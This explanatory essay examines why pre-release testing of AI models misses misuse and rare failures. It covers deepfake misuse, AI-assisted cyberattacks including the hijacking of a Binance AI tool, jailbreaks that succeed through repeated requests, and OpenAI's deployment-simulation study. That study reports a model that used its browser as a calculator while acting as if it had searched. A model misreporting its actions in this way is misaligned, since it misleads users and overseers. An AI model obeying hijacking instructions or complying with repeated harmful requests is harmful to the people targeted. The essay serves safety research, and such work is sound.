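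The scale of misuse was harder to foresee. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022, a month after the release, a new technique let users train an image model to depict a particular person, using a handful of pictures of them. Anyone with photographs online became a possible target. A careful test in August would have shown that the model could make sexual images, but it could not have measured what the model would do with that technique, which did not yet exist.

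By 2025, video developers could learn from the history of image models, so they had less excuse for failing to foresee misuse. But the study by Kamachee and colleagues is retrospective. A proper test of foreseeability would rank new models by their data, safeguards and form of release before anyone used them, then compare the ranking with later misuse. Wan would have been hard to rank correctly, because Alibaba reported, in one sentence, that it had scored and filtered all the training data for sexual content. A forecaster who believed this might have placed Wan among the safer models. Of the ten developers in the study, only Nvidia, which makes Cosmos, described testing for sexual content in its technical report. Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten for details and received one brief reply.

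### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks changed quickly in 2026. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

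The attackers used agent software that others had built for authorised security testing. They ran it on "cheap, capable open models" or on hosted models, buying access from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program to break into the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people.

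Tests before release had mostly measured whether a model could complete a difficult attack alone. AISI, for example, reported that two cheap open-weight models never completed its 20-hour practice attack. Even if accurate, that result gives little comfort, because an attacker can look for easier targets. Suppose an agent checks 100,000 organisations, 1% of them have left a known flaw unrepaired, and the agent exploits the flaw in one case out of ten. It would break into 100 organisations, even if it failed every time against a single well-maintained network.

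Developers had partly anticipated this danger. OpenAI's definition of High covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. But each developer assesses its own models, and an attacker can choose the cheapest adequate model from any developer. When access is resold, the hosted model's refusals and filters still apply, but the developer no longer knows who the user is, and banning one account may only send the reseller to another.

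No test of a model's hacking ability would have revealed the weak point that hackers exploited at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, when they stole about $6.3 billion in late October 2026. Binance's investigation, as Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

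If Segal is right, the outcome depended on what Binance's tool had permission to do, whose instructions it would accept and who checked its actions, and hardly at all on how much a model could teach an attacker. The tool's maker could test how well it resists hijacking in general, but only Binance could test it with the permissions it had there.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Testers miss some failures because they are rare. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/10,000, so the upper limit on the failure rate, at the 95% confidence level, is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number of trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

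At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, a model used a billion times would fail 300,000 times. At a rate of one in a million, it would fail 1,000 times, and 10,000 trials would have only a 1% chance of showing even one failure. To rule out a rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

OpenAI tested whether DALL-E 2 would copy pictures from its training data. An earlier model had reproduced a training picture for a few hundred of 50,000 prompts. After OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the training data, a new model copied none. That result is still compatible with a copying rate of up to 6 in 100,000. Early users had made over 3 million pictures by 18 May 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), so up to about 180 of those could have been copies. The real number was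 probably lower, because OpenAI took its test prompts from the captions of training pictures, which should provoke copying more than ordinary requests do.

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone keeps asking. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models, without any tricks to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests over that many attempts. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least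 on Olmo's answers.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a test is too small to show. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour. In a larger set of requests, the most dangerous one is usually more dangerous, and they found that this increase often follows a regular pattern:

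ln(−ln p(n)) = c − d × ln n

Here only one request in n produces the behaviour with probability p(n) or higher. The constants c and d come from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 produces the behaviour once in a million answers, and the most dangerous in 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Then the tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by two thirds, from 13.8 to 9.2, and each further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast probability is about 0.2% for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

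The team used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000. For misuse involving dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value from 0.1% to 10%, but the test requests alone might have produced no failure at all. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts came that close, and about a third were too low.

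Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for key terms. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase, and they think the method could extend that far but did not test it. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of request as the testers, whereas a real attacker changes the request when it fails.

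Angell and colleagues later improved parts of the method by estimating the probability of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of one chosen sentence. They alter the model's internals to make it give harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They report that such estimates can predict average and worst-case harm on requests outside the test. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast depends heavily on how the testers phrase their requests.

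In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. If one prompt in ten passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, the overall probability is one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. But they studied excessively long and repetitive answers to program-generated prompts, and they warn against reading their probabilities as rates in actual use.

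### A forecast checked against real use

Developers publish reports on the misuse they have stopped, but these are hard to compare with the safety report released with the model, because they describe the accounts the company caught, while the safety report mostly gives test scores. A fair comparison needs the same measurement before and after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

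In one study, researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader counted them in the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at the real rates.

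The simulation's predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. For forbidden content, which is all that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well as the simulation on average, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was most useful where rates did change, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

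Williams and colleagues made their worst error on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, and expect some of these to be fixable.

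Realistic conversations also made the tests harder to recognise. A detector model labelled at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Outsiders can use the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but the typical error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

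The study did not test the formula from 2025, and its method is still unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The method also predicts how a model will behave with its usual users, but it is of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a determined attacker or to requests that people will make only once a new tool makes them possible.

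### Models that change after release

After release, users fine-tune open-weight models, attach adapters, build easier interfaces and connect them to other models. Kamachee and colleagues found that these altered versions, rather than the originals, are a major source of misuse. People also use separate tools to turn still pictures from image generators into video, so an image model can contribute to videos that it can't produce itself. None of the ten video developers reported testing a fine-tuned version for sexual content. OpenAI did include harmful fine-tuning in its worst-case estimate for gpt-oss, but it could use only the methods available at the time.

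Altered versions of a model are difficult to remove. CivitAI banned models that depict real people in May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies. Users then collected more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Hosted models also change when developers add tools or revise the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues found that the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the instructions and changes in what people ask may each explain part of this variation. A developer therefore has reason to repeat its tests when it adds a major feature, even if the underlying model stays the same.

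### What testing still contributes

Testing before release is most useful when its results decide who gets the model and with which safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview reached its level of hacking ability seven months earlier than the trend in benchmark scores had predicted, but Anthropic recognised the ability in time to restrict access. OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2 to a limited group, whose reports of sensitive and biased pictures helped the company improve the safeguards. According to its safety report on the video model Sora 2, OpenAI later released that model by invitation and restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people. Developers can take such precautions without knowing exactly how people would misuse a feature.

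Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on a new model can still help after an unsafe one is available. They cite evidence from digital piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14% although the pirated copies still existed. Many people who make sexual images of others are teenagers with little technical skill, so small obstacles may stop a good number of them. The argument is weaker for a criminal group that needs only one adequate model and has the skill to set it up.

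Monitoring can correct a wrong forecast if the developer can act on the results. A company that expected 2 cases per 100,000 and finds 35 can investigate, add a filter or withdraw the feature. Kamachee and colleagues suggest offering a model as a hosted service first, even if the developer plans to release its weights, so that the developer sees some real misuse before taking that irreversible step.

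Possible victims have to provide some of the protection themselves. In September 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and urged countries to strengthen their defences (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026). The NCSC's evidence supports him. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Current attack software is also noisy enough on a network for defenders to notice easily, though the agency warns that future versions may be quieter.
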